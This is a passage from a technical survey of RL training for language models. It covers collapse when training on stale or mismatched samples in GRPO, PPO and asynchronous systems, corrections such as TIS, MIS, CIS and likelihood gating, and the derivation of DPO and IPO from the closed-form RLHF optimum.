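| School mathematics, verifiable | Rho 1B | 52.2% correct | 52.6% correct | 68% |

The gain was largest in mathematics because running generation and training in parallel helps most when they take about equally long. There they took 12.2 and 12.8 seconds, and the average step fell from 25.5 to 15.1 seconds. The 25% for summaries also includes the effect of the faster vLLM engine, which only the asynchronous run used to generate samples. In the chatbot and mathematics tasks, both runs used vLLM. PPO's win rate on the chatbot task also barely changed, from 53.0% with fresh samples to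 52.6% with samples one update old.

Using the remaining idle time was less clearly beneficial. Training two or three times on each batch of summaries gave the two smaller models a higher win rate for the same number of samples. Generating four summaries per prompt and training on only the best and worst let the 2.8-billion-parameter model reach the same win rate about 2.5 times as fast as synchronous training. With both changes, however, the policy drifted further from its starting point by the time it reached a given win rate.

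### Staleness with verifiable rewards

Collapse is more common in recent experiments on tasks with checkable answers. *GAC* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on the MATH problems and varied only the age of the samples. Training on fresh samples was stable. With samples 8 updates old, training collapsed after about step 220. The runs with samples 16 and 32 updates old collapsed at about steps 150 and 130 and did not recover.

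*BAPO* (2025) also found GRPO less stable with older samples. As staleness increased, clipping affected more tokens and the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell faster. The policy narrowed faster with stale samples than in the on-policy run, which suggests that fresh samples are not the main cause of narrowing.

How far a policy has moved from its samples depends on both the number of updates and the size of each one. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They trained Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on MATH, and copied the new weights to the sampling software every 8, 16 or 32 updates. Both models gave the same results. The table shows the number of updates before collapse.

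| Updates between copies | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run was stable when the interval multiplied by the learning rate was $1.6\times10^{-6}$ or less, and every run collapsed when it was $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more. Doubling the interval therefore roughly halves the highest safe learning rate.

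Among the runs that collapsed, the timing depended only on the learning rate. Halving it doubled the number of updates before collapse, so a lower learning rate can delay collapse without preventing it. With 32 updates between copies, the 3-billion-parameter model collapsed after 320 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, but at $8\times10^{-8}$ it trained for about 1,400 updates without collapsing. Both runs could have appeared stable after 300 updates. In runs near the boundary between stability and collapse, an obvious warning sign appeared only shortly before the collapse, when successive gradients pointed in increasingly similar directions.

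The pattern in the table looks regular partly because of rounding. Song and colleagues recorded the time of each collapse as one of the times they copied the weights, so with an interval of 32 the recorded times can only be multiples of 32. *GAC* found that training collapsed sooner with older samples, which doesn't fit a timing rule based on the learning rate alone. Most settings in the table were run only once per model, and none used fresh samples throughout.

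These boundaries don't apply to other set-ups. Li, Li and colleagues made 4, 8 or 16 updates per round of sampling, at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and trained for 1,600 updates. They report average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for GRPO, DAPO and GSPO. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that uses a single ratio for each response, averaged over its tokens.

| Algorithm | 4 updates per round | 8 updates | 16 updates |
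|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.1% | 49.1% | 48.6% |
| DAPO | 51.2% | 51.5% | 48.8% |
| GSPO | 52.4% | 50.1% | 49.0% |

Increasing the number of updates between copies from 4 to 16 lowered scores by 0.5 to 3.4 points, and no run collapsed. But when Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on the same collection of problems, at the same learning rate and with 16 updates between copies, it collapsed after 64 updates. The starting models differed, because Li, Li and colleagues used the base version, and other settings may have differed too. Song and colleagues describe their limits as specific to a model and set-up, so a developer can't treat "16 updates old" as safe or unsafe in general.

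Li, Li and colleagues' method applies a random test to each token and counts those that pass as samples from the current model. Even with 16 updates per round, between 80% and 95% of tokens passed. This suggests that most token probabilities had changed little, which may help explain why their runs were so robust.

Safeguards can also determine whether training on stale samples collapses. Zheng, Lin and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, on mathematics with verifiable rewards. Such models are especially sensitive to staleness because an update can change the router's choice and abruptly change a token's probability. With one update per round, the most stable method was a basic policy gradient with a correction for training-inference mismatch. With two or four updates, training collapsed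 early unless it used both clipping and routing replay, which makes the model reuse its earlier choice of subnetworks during the update.

Replaying the choices made by the training software was enough to keep training stable at two updates per round. At four and eight updates, the replay had to use the choices made by the sampling software. Staleness made collapse more likely in these experiments, but once training was stable, fresh and stale samples led to similar peak accuracy.

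Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, argue that stale data can be as informative as fresh data if the algorithm uses it properly. Their method, M2PO, leaves out the tokens that contribute most to extreme importance ratios. They report that in tests on six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, training was stable on data at least 256 updates old and matched the performance of on-policy training. Old samples therefore don't have to cause collapse, although this result depends on a loss designed for them.

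### How samples age while training runs

Researchers chose the staleness in the experiments above, but in a fully asynchronous system it depends on how long the model takes to write each response and how long the response then waits for the trainer. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) first ran a controlled test on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, using mathematics with verifiable rewards. They set a maximum age for the samples. Higher limits again slowed early learning without causing collapse, and the slowdown was clearest with a limit of eight updates.

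They then divided the age of a response into two parts. If version $v_t$ of the model wrote token $t$, the response was complete at version $c$, and the trainer used it at version $j$, its average staleness is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(j-v_t)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c-v_t)}_{\text{while writing}}+\underbrace{(j-c)}_{\text{while waiting}}.$$

Suppose version 10 of the model generated the first half of a response, version 12 generated the rest, and the trainer used it at version 17. On average, the response's tokens were six updates old by then, one from generation and five from waiting. When generation is faster than training, finished responses pile up and the wait keeps growing, even though the trainer already has all the data it can use.

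Li, Ling and colleagues' system, PACE, controls this backlog by discarding surplus responses. If 150 responses are waiting and the target is 100, it aims to discard a third. Always discarding the oldest could skew training towards easy problems, because difficult problems often need long responses, which age more while they are being written. PACE counts waiting time in full but gives less weight to writing time if the updated model still assigns similar probabilities to the part of the response already written.

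The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. In the tool-use task, a 4-billion-parameter model alternated between reasoning and running code. Each figure comes from the run's best checkpoint in the first 300 training steps.

| Method | Mathematics, 8B model | Mathematics with tools, 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, no filtering | 36.3% | 29.2% |
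| Asynchronous with M2PO | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| PACE, discarding by age alone | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

Without filtering, asynchronous training scored 5 points below synchronous training on ordinary mathematics and 16 points below with tools. These are best-checkpoint scores, so they don't show how much of the gap came from slower learning and how much from instability. M2PO recovered only about half of the loss on ordinary mathematics and 60% with tools. This is a weaker result than in the M2PO paper, though here M2PO served as a baseline for a competing method. PACE scored slightly above synchronous training in both tasks, so good results did not require completely fresh samples.

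Accuracy after a fixed number of steps also understates the benefit of using older samples, because each step takes less time. In a timing test on six GPUs, a step took 97.0 seconds with synchronous training, 26.2 with unfiltered asynchronous training and 28.2 with PACE. A model can therefore learn more per hour even if it learns somewhat less from each update. On ordinary mathematics, PACE matched synchronous training with 47% less GPU time.

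## Is training on perfectly fresh samples stable?

Training on perfectly fresh samples can be stable, but several runs have collapsed even though they sampled new responses before every update. Some of these runs were not actually on-policy, because the program that generated the responses and the program that trained the model gave the same token different probabilities under the same weights. In a 2026 experiment, removing this training-inference mismatch prevented the collapse. Other researchers point to a different weakness, that PPO's clipping has no effect when each batch is used for only one update.

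### How the same weights give two policies

Teams usually generate responses with an inference engine such as vLLM and update the weights with a training library such as PyTorch's FSDP. In theory, both do the same calculation, but computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of its terms. Most language models train in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If a program rounds after every addition, adding 0.003 to 1 twice leaves 1, because each sum rounds back down to 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.006, and adding that to 1 rounds up to 1.0078.

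The two programs add numbers in different orders because they use different kernels, the GPU routines that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication. The order can also change within one program, because a kernel may divide its work differently when it processes more responses at once.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the probabilities that sampling and training software gave to the same tokens from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The sampling software generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers", and both programs gave most of these tokens almost the same probability. After "states", however, the training software gave a 56% probability to a colon and a blank line instead. When the same researchers trained a smaller model, the average gap in log-probability was small, but the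 largest gap in a batch could come close to 1. A gap of 1 means that one program gives a token about 2.7 times the probability that the other does.

Mixture-of-experts models are more vulnerable because a tiny numerical difference can change the router's choice of expert. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared such a model with a conventional "dense" one. In the dense model, the differences between the programs stayed close to zero, as expected from rounding error. In the mixture-of-experts model, a few were very large, and large differences became more common when the routers disagreed at more layers. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the mismatch also grew during training in a mixture-of-experts model but stayed steady in a dense one.

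The mismatch biases the gradient. If $\mu_\theta$ is the policy in the sampling software and $\pi_\theta$ the policy in the training software, an uncorrected policy gradient estimates

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

although the average should run over responses from $\pi_\theta$. For rewards of 0 or 1, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, prove that the error is at most $2B\Delta T^2$. Here $T$ is the length of the response, $\Delta$ limits the difference between the two programs' probabilities at any one token, and $B$ limits the size of one token's gradient. The length counts twice because each token adds an error of its own and also changes the text that later tokens follow. A response of 8,000 tokens therefore has a limit 64 times as high as one of 1,000, though the actual error may be far below it.

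### The discovery in 2025

The problem became widely known in August 2025, when Yao, Liu and colleagues pointed out that separate programs turn nominally on-policy training into off-policy training. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, they found tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0. Their remedy, truncated importance sampling (TIS), multiplies each token's gradient by

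$$\min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\,C\right).$$

The cap $C$, often 2, stops a few tokens from dominating the update but adds some bias. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, a later version of the work, reports that TIS improved training at ordinary BF16 precision. Several training frameworks, including verl and OpenRLHF, soon adopted TIS.

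In September, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab published kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This makes sampling repeatable but slower, and it doesn't by itself make the sampling software produce the same numbers as the training software.

Later that month, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) described four failed GRPO runs with a tool-using Qwen model of 14 billion parameters. Each run sampled 1,024 responses per step. The on-policy runs used them all in one update, while the off-policy runs split them into four updates of 256. Both kinds collapsed as their gradients suddenly grew, and the usual fixes did not help. Because even the on-policy runs failed, Liu and colleagues suspected the software. They proposed masked importance sampling (MIS), which discards any response whose importance ratio for the whole sequence is too large. Li and Liu (2025) later argued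 that mismatch can harm training because its bias pushes the model towards the wrong solution and its variance can stop learning.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced the mismatch to the number format. FP16 uses 16 bits, as BF16 does, but it has 10 bits for the fraction where BF16 has 7, so its steps are eight times as fine. In FP16, the sum above comes to about 1.0059 in either order. FP16 covers a much smaller range of numbers than BF16, so tiny gradients can round to zero. The standard solution is to multiply the loss by a large number before computing the gradients, then divide the gradients by the same number.

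Switching from BF16 to FP16 did not make the model better. Before any further training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved about 30% of problems from the AIME mathematics competition in BF16 and 31% in FP16. But the training and inference software agreed more closely in FP16, and Qi and colleagues report steadier and faster training with several algorithms and model families. They also point out a problem that reweighting the gradient cannot solve. Training improves the policy as the training software computes it, but users get the policy as the inference software computes it, and the best weights for one may not be the best for the other.

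### Removing the mismatch

To test whether mismatch causes collapse, the 2026 diagnostic study introduced VeXact, a sampling engine whose token probabilities match the training software's to the last bit. VeXact uses the same model code and kernels as the training software, and its kernels always add numbers in the same order. Fixing this order makes the kernels slower, so VeXact is a diagnostic tool.

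The main comparison used REINFORCE with one update per batch and no clipping. Advantages were the rewards minus the batch average, divided by the batch's standard deviation. In each pair of runs, one sampled with vLLM and the other with VeXact. The larger model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. Its runs trained on math problems with checkable answers, using batches of 512, responses of up to 20,480 tokens and 64 H100 GPUs.

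| Measure | vLLM, before the decline | vLLM, after the decline | VeXact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.574 | 0.255 | 0.753 |
| Validation reward, AIME 2024 | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run improved at first but began to decline after step 280, while the VeXact run kept improving. The same happened with a dense 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on responses of up to 8,192 tokens, where rewards and gradients were unstable under vLLM and training was much steadier under VeXact. Both runs in each pair drew new samples from the latest weights before every update, so resampling cannot explain why only one collapsed. The result also fits Zheng, Lin and colleagues' finding that, with one update per round, the most stable method was a policy gradient with a correction for mismatch.

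The study then trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, making four updates per batch. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. The vLLM runs obtained the old probabilities for the importance ratio in two different ways:

- **Recomputation** runs the sampled tokens through the training software again. The reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after about step 1,665.
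- **Bypass** uses the probabilities that the sampling software recorded. The reward fell to about 0.4 and did not collapse further.

VeXact was also more stable with two other random seeds, a different set of problems and a small Llama model. Its GRPO runs used samples up to three updates old, so this slight staleness did no visible harm once the mismatch was gone.

Recomputation takes both probabilities in the ratio from the training software, so the ratio reflects staleness but not mismatch. In the vLLM run with recomputation, the measured KL divergence from the old policy stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

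Bypass divides by the right probability, but the gradient still comes from the training software, so an update can make a good token more likely in the training software but less likely in the sampling software. In the first ten steps of a test on school mathematics, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none with VeXact.

Existing corrections came close to the exact result. The best combination applied TIS with a cap of 2 and discarded whole responses with too much accumulated mismatch. Developers may therefore get most of the benefit without an exact bitwise match, but most teams don't have an exact run to check their corrections against, as this study did.

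### When one update is worse than two

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, found a collapse that mismatch does not obviously explain. They used GRPO to train the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct model on Countdown, a task where the model combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For each batch, they sampled eight responses to each of 128 prompts, then made either one update on the whole batch or two updates, each on half the prompts. Training stayed stable with two updates, but with one, the reward rose at first and then collapsed as the policy moved far from its starting point.

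Noisy gradients are an unlikely reason for the collapse, because each update in the collapsed run averaged over twice as many responses as in the two-update runs. Run length doesn't seem to explain it either. The one-update run lasted 800 steps, while the main two-update runs lasted 500. But a GRPO run with 16 updates per batch also lasted 800 steps and remained stable, although it ended with a lower reward than runs with fewer updates.

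Zhang, Kim and colleagues blame the missing trust region. The gradient that GRPO uses for one token is

$$\mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}}\;A_t\,\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}}$ is 0 if clipping removes the token and 1 otherwise. With one update per batch, $\rho_t$ is always 1, so clipping never removes anything. With two updates, clipping can remove tokens from the second half of the batch if the first update has already moved their probabilities too far.

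They tested the two roles of the ratio separately, with two updates per batch. Removing $\rho_t$ as a weight but keeping the clipping made little difference. Keeping the weight but removing the clipping made GRPO unstable within 300 steps. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, that clipping matters much more in GRPO than importance sampling does.

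Updates can also be limited without clipping. Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide advantages by the standard deviation, remained stable for 300 steps without clipping and reached a final reward of 0.73, compared with 0.74 with clipping. Zhang, Kim and colleagues attribute the stability to Dr. GRPO's smaller updates. In a run with two updates per batch, ordinary clipping restrains only the second, because the ratio is always 1 for the first.

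### Likelihood gating

Their alternative, Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO), works without an old policy. It rests on the fact that changing a probability is more disruptive when that probability is already close to 0 or 1. If an outcome has probability $p$ and an update changes it by a small amount $\delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is at least about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

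The same change in $p$ therefore produces about 25 times as much divergence at $p=0.99$ as at $p=0.5$. LGPO leaves out any response whose tokens have an average log-probability above −0.15, or a typical token probability above about 0.86.

With this rule, one-update training remained stable on Countdown and for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, where GRPO's performance declined sharply late in training. When GRPO was stable, LGPO did about as well. Across mathematics benchmarks, LGPO averaged 26.0% and 34.0% with two models, while GRPO averaged 25.5% and 33.0%. LGPO also cut the time for one pass over the data from 3.37 hours to 2.85 because it does not recompute old probabilities.

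Discarding the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so the benefit doesn't come simply from training on less data. LGPO removed about a quarter of the tokens on Countdown. Nearly half of these had zero advantage and would have taught the model nothing, and most of the others came from wrong answers. Training collapsed when the gate let through the wrong answers that had a high probability under the model, possibly because a wrong answer also contains many correct steps and the update makes all of them less likely.

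### Could mismatch explain both collapses?

Zhang, Kim and colleagues used verl with a separate sampling engine and recomputed the old probabilities with the training software. That makes the ratio exactly 1 in a one-update run, even if the sampling engine used slightly different probabilities. They don't report measuring or correcting this mismatch, so their "fully on-policy" run was probably slightly off-policy, much like the vLLM runs in the VeXact comparison.

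| | VeXact study, main comparison | Zhang, Kim and colleagues, Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Scale of the advantages | Standard deviation over the batch | Standard deviation over the responses to one prompt |
| Model | Qwen3, 1.7B and 30B | Qwen2.5, 3B |
| Learning rate | Not listed | $10^{-6}$ |
| Timing of the decline | After step 280 in the 30B vLLM run | Late in an 800-step run |
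| One update, ordinary sampling software | Unstable | Collapsed |
| One update, exact sampling software | Stable | Not tested |

Mismatch may contribute to the collapse, but it can't be the only cause, because the stable two-update run on Countdown used the same software. A lack of clipping isn't always enough to cause collapse either, since the exact REINFORCE runs had no clipping and remained stable. Collapse may require both conditions. Mismatch could produce harmful updates, and clipping could remove enough of them to keep a run stable.

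The difference in algorithms might also explain part of the contrast. If only one of eight answers to a prompt is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.6. If advantages are instead scaled over a batch in which half of all answers are correct, the same answer gets an advantage of 1. GRPO can therefore take larger steps on such prompts, which makes a missing limit more dangerous. Running the one-update Countdown experiment with VeXact would show how much of its collapse came from mismatch.

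One-update training with ordinary software does not always fail. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter dense model at BF16 precision on responses of up to 20,000 tokens, with one update per batch and no correction for mismatch. The model learned normally throughout the experiment.

### Does the optimisation create the mismatch?

Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that the mismatch can change during training even when the software stays the same. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with one update per batch, no KL penalty and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The mismatch rose sharply at about step 300, just as validation accuracy collapsed. Most corrections based on importance ratios only delayed the collapse, though token-level TIS prevented it. A learning rate of $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch low with the same software, so its size must also depend on how training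 changes the weights.

Their theoretical argument concerns the expected improvement from one update. If $b$ is the bias of the gradient estimate, $V$ its variance, $\eta$ the learning rate and $L$ a limit on how quickly the true gradient changes, the improvement is at least

$$\eta\Big(1-\frac{L\eta}{2}\Big)\|\nabla J\|^2+\eta(1-L\eta)\,\langle\nabla J,b\rangle-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\big(V+\|b\|^2\big).$$

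Halving a small learning rate roughly halves the progress in the first term but cuts the penalty in the last term to a quarter. If the bias in the middle term points away from the true gradient, a lower learning rate slows the damage only as much as it slows the learning.

Using a low learning rate from the start slows training, so they lower it only when instability seems likely. In their runs, the average response length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 near step 100, well before the collapse. They halve the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its original value. Each interval is about 1.8 times the number of steps from the start of training to the jump in length. For the 4-billion-parameter model, intervals of 125 and 204 steps kept training stable, while 250 steps only postponed the collapse. The factor of 1.8 comes from two models,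 so it may not hold for others.

They also tested FP16, and the run collapsed much as it had in BF16, but the same schedule stabilised it. So although FP16 reduces rounding errors, it doesn't guarantee a stable run.

This account is compatible with the VeXact experiment. A small mismatch could bias the updates, which could then move the weights to a region where rounding causes a larger mismatch. Matching the software exactly would break that loop, and smaller updates might too. The learning-rate experiment shows that optimisation affects the mismatch, but the mismatch could still be harmful.

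### Where to correct the mismatch

The mismatch also limits how much a team can speed up sampling by using lower precision. FP8 formats store numbers in 8 bits, and the one that Qiu and colleagues used has only 3 bits for the fraction. Using FP8 in the main layers sped up response generation by 10–20% with a dense 8-billion-parameter model and 30–50% with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The dense model's accuracy fell without a correction, but with TIS both models learned about as well as with BF16 sampling. Keeping the router in BF16 also removed much of the extra mismatch in the larger model.

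Yu and colleagues argue that a fixed cap like the one in TIS treats tokens unequally. Let $p$ be a token's probability in the training software, and let $e^{\varepsilon}$ be its odds there divided by its odds in the sampling software. The ratio that corrects for mismatch is then

$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

If the odds differ by a factor of 3, the ratio is 2 for a token with $p=0.5$ but only 1.02 for one with $p=0.99$. A cap of 2 would let the second token's odds differ by a factor of 101 before it took effect. Yu and colleagues' measurements show that large differences in odds are about equally unusual at every probability, so they limit the odds directly. In terms of the ratio, their method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), uses

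$$\min\big(k,\;1+\lambda(1-p)\big),\qquad \lambda=2.3,$$

with a small adjustment so that the cap does not act on rounding errors in the recorded probabilities. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with standard deviations over three seeds.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
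| No correction | 31.0 ± 0.2 | 35.8 ± 1.1 | 68.3 ± 0.3 |
| FP16 | 31.0 ± 0.4 | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 68.5 ± 0.3 |
| Exact ratio, no cap | 32.5 ± 1.2 | 35.5 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.3 |
| TIS | 31.4 ± 2.5 | 36.0 ± 0.5 | 69.1 ± 0.3 |
| IcePop, which drops tokens with extreme ratios | 34.2 ± 0.6 | 36.7 ± 0.7 | 69.0 ± 0.5 |
| CIS | 34.8 ± 0.3 | 37.2 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 0.6 |

CIS had the highest average each time, but its lead over IcePop was less than a point. FP16 barely helped, probably because finer rounding does not guarantee that the two programs' routers agree.

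Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, return to the problem that users get the policy in the sampling software. Let $J(\pi_k)$ and $J(\mu_k)$ be the expected rewards of the training and sampling policies after $k$ updates. The improvement that matters is

$$J(\mu_{k+1})-J(\mu_k)=\big[J(\pi_{k+1})-J(\mu_k)\big]+\big[J(\mu_{k+1})-J(\pi_{k+1})\big].$$

Their goal is to keep the left-hand side from going negative, which they call monotonic inference policy improvement. Their method first makes a TIS-corrected update, which aims to increase the first bracket. It then copies the new weights to the sampling software, generates validation responses and estimates the second bracket. If the training software gives higher probabilities to the good responses than the sampling software does, part of the apparent improvement may not carry over to the sampling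 software. When the estimate is too low, the method restores the previous weights. This lowers the risk of a bad update but does not guarantee improvement.

In tests with FP8 sampling on mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the new method reached an average accuracy of 66.7%, compared with 64.4% for GRPO, 63.4% for MIS and 65.7% for learning-rate decay. Only the new method avoided a later collapse or sharp decline, so learning-rate decay does not reliably prevent instability when the mismatch is large. Rejecting 67% of updates at random still led to collapse, while using the method's estimate to reject 53.5% kept training stable. The method adds computation because it samples validation responses after every update.

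### What may carry over to RLHF

All these training experiments used verifiable rewards, but the mismatch arises before the response is scored, so any RLHF system with separate sampling and training software can have it. In *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 600-million-parameter model only for writing shorter responses, a task that involves no mathematics or right answers. Any working algorithm should teach this within a few steps, but training did not converge at the software's default precision.

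The damage is probably smaller in a typical RLHF run, because its shorter responses lower the limit on the gradient error. RLHF also usually includes a KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.001 did not prevent collapse in the one-update Countdown run, but InstructGPT and Zheng and colleagues used larger coefficients, 0.02 and 0.05 respectively, though these values are not strictly comparable because the rewards have different scales.

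Findings about the need for clipping may generalize least well to other setups. With two updates per batch, Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO runs did not need clipping, but GRPO on Countdown became unstable without it. The number of updates per batch alone therefore does not determine whether a run needs clipping.

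## How can a model be trained on preferences without sampling from it?

The policy that maximises the RLHF objective has a known formula. Sampling from the model is one way to move it towards that policy, but the formula also allows training on a fixed set of responses. Some offline methods turn the formula into a loss on pairs of responses, and others use it to weight the examples in ordinary fine-tuning. Both need data that include the responses that training should make more likely.

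### The best policy in closed form

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]=\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}.$$

The second form just rewrites the reward as $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$. The terms $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ do not add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum, $Z$, makes them a probability distribution:

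$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then becomes $\beta\log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise, only $\pi = \pi^*$ maximizes the objective. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives this proof, which was already well known.

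Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and $\beta=0.5$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × $e^{r/\beta}$ | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.10 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.45 |

B's probability rises from 10% to 45%, and the KL penalty stops it from going further. With $\beta=0.1$ it would rise to more than 99.9%, and with $\beta=5$ only to 12%.

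Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. PPO and similar algorithms avoid the problem by sampling. They reduce the KL divergence of the model from $\pi^*$. This divergence is an average over the model's own responses, and $Z$ only adds a constant to it.

### DPO: a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to make $Z$ cancel. Taking the logarithm of the formula and solving for the reward gives

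$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

For B, this is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, as it should be.

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ drops out of the difference. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the policy:

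$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The quantity $\hat r$ is an implicit reward, so DPO needs no separate reward model. In the example, people prefer B to A with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. With many comparisons, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 1. For that, B's odds must grow by a factor of $e^2\approx7.4$, which again brings its probability to 45%.

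The gradient for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

so each update makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is 0.5 at the start, when the policy equals the reference policy, and falls to 0.05 once the preferred response leads by 3. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model could degenerate.

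Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as stable and computationally light, "eliminating the need for sampling from the LM during fine-tuning". Their standard procedure still samples two responses to each prompt from the reference policy before training, and people compare them. If the data come from some other model, they suggest fine-tuning on the preferred responses first, so that the reference policy resembles the source of the data.

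They also use the formula to explain why PPO can be unstable. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the reward would not change the best policy, but the policy gradient can have high variance if this term is not subtracted. PPO has to learn a value function to use as a baseline in its place, and that function can be hard to train. In this explanation, the instability comes from a missing or badly learned baseline, which RLOO and GRPO address while still sampling from the model.

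### IPO: a target that stays finite

DPO matches the RLHF optimum only if the data show how often people prefer each response. Preference datasets often have just one verdict per pair. Suppose three people compare A with B, and each has a 73% chance of preferring B. All three will choose B 39% of the time. When they do, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, so DPO pushes A's probability towards zero whatever the value of $\beta$.

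Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identified this weakness and suggested why ordinary RLHF may suffer less from it. In practice, reward models underfit such one-sided data and give finite scores, so the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO lacks this protection because it leaves out the reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the reward with $p(y\succ\mu)$, the probability that people prefer $y$ to a response drawn from $\mu$, the distribution that produced the data. This quantity cannot exceed 1. The same closed form applies, so the best policy satisfies

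$$h(y,y')=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}=\frac{p(y\succ\mu)-p(y'\succ\mu)}{\beta}.$$

In practice, the software has only individual verdicts. IPO counts each pair twice, with a target of $1/\beta$ for the preferred response over the rejected one and a target of 0 for the reverse order. Averaging the two squared errors gives, up to a constant,

$$\Big(h(y_w,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

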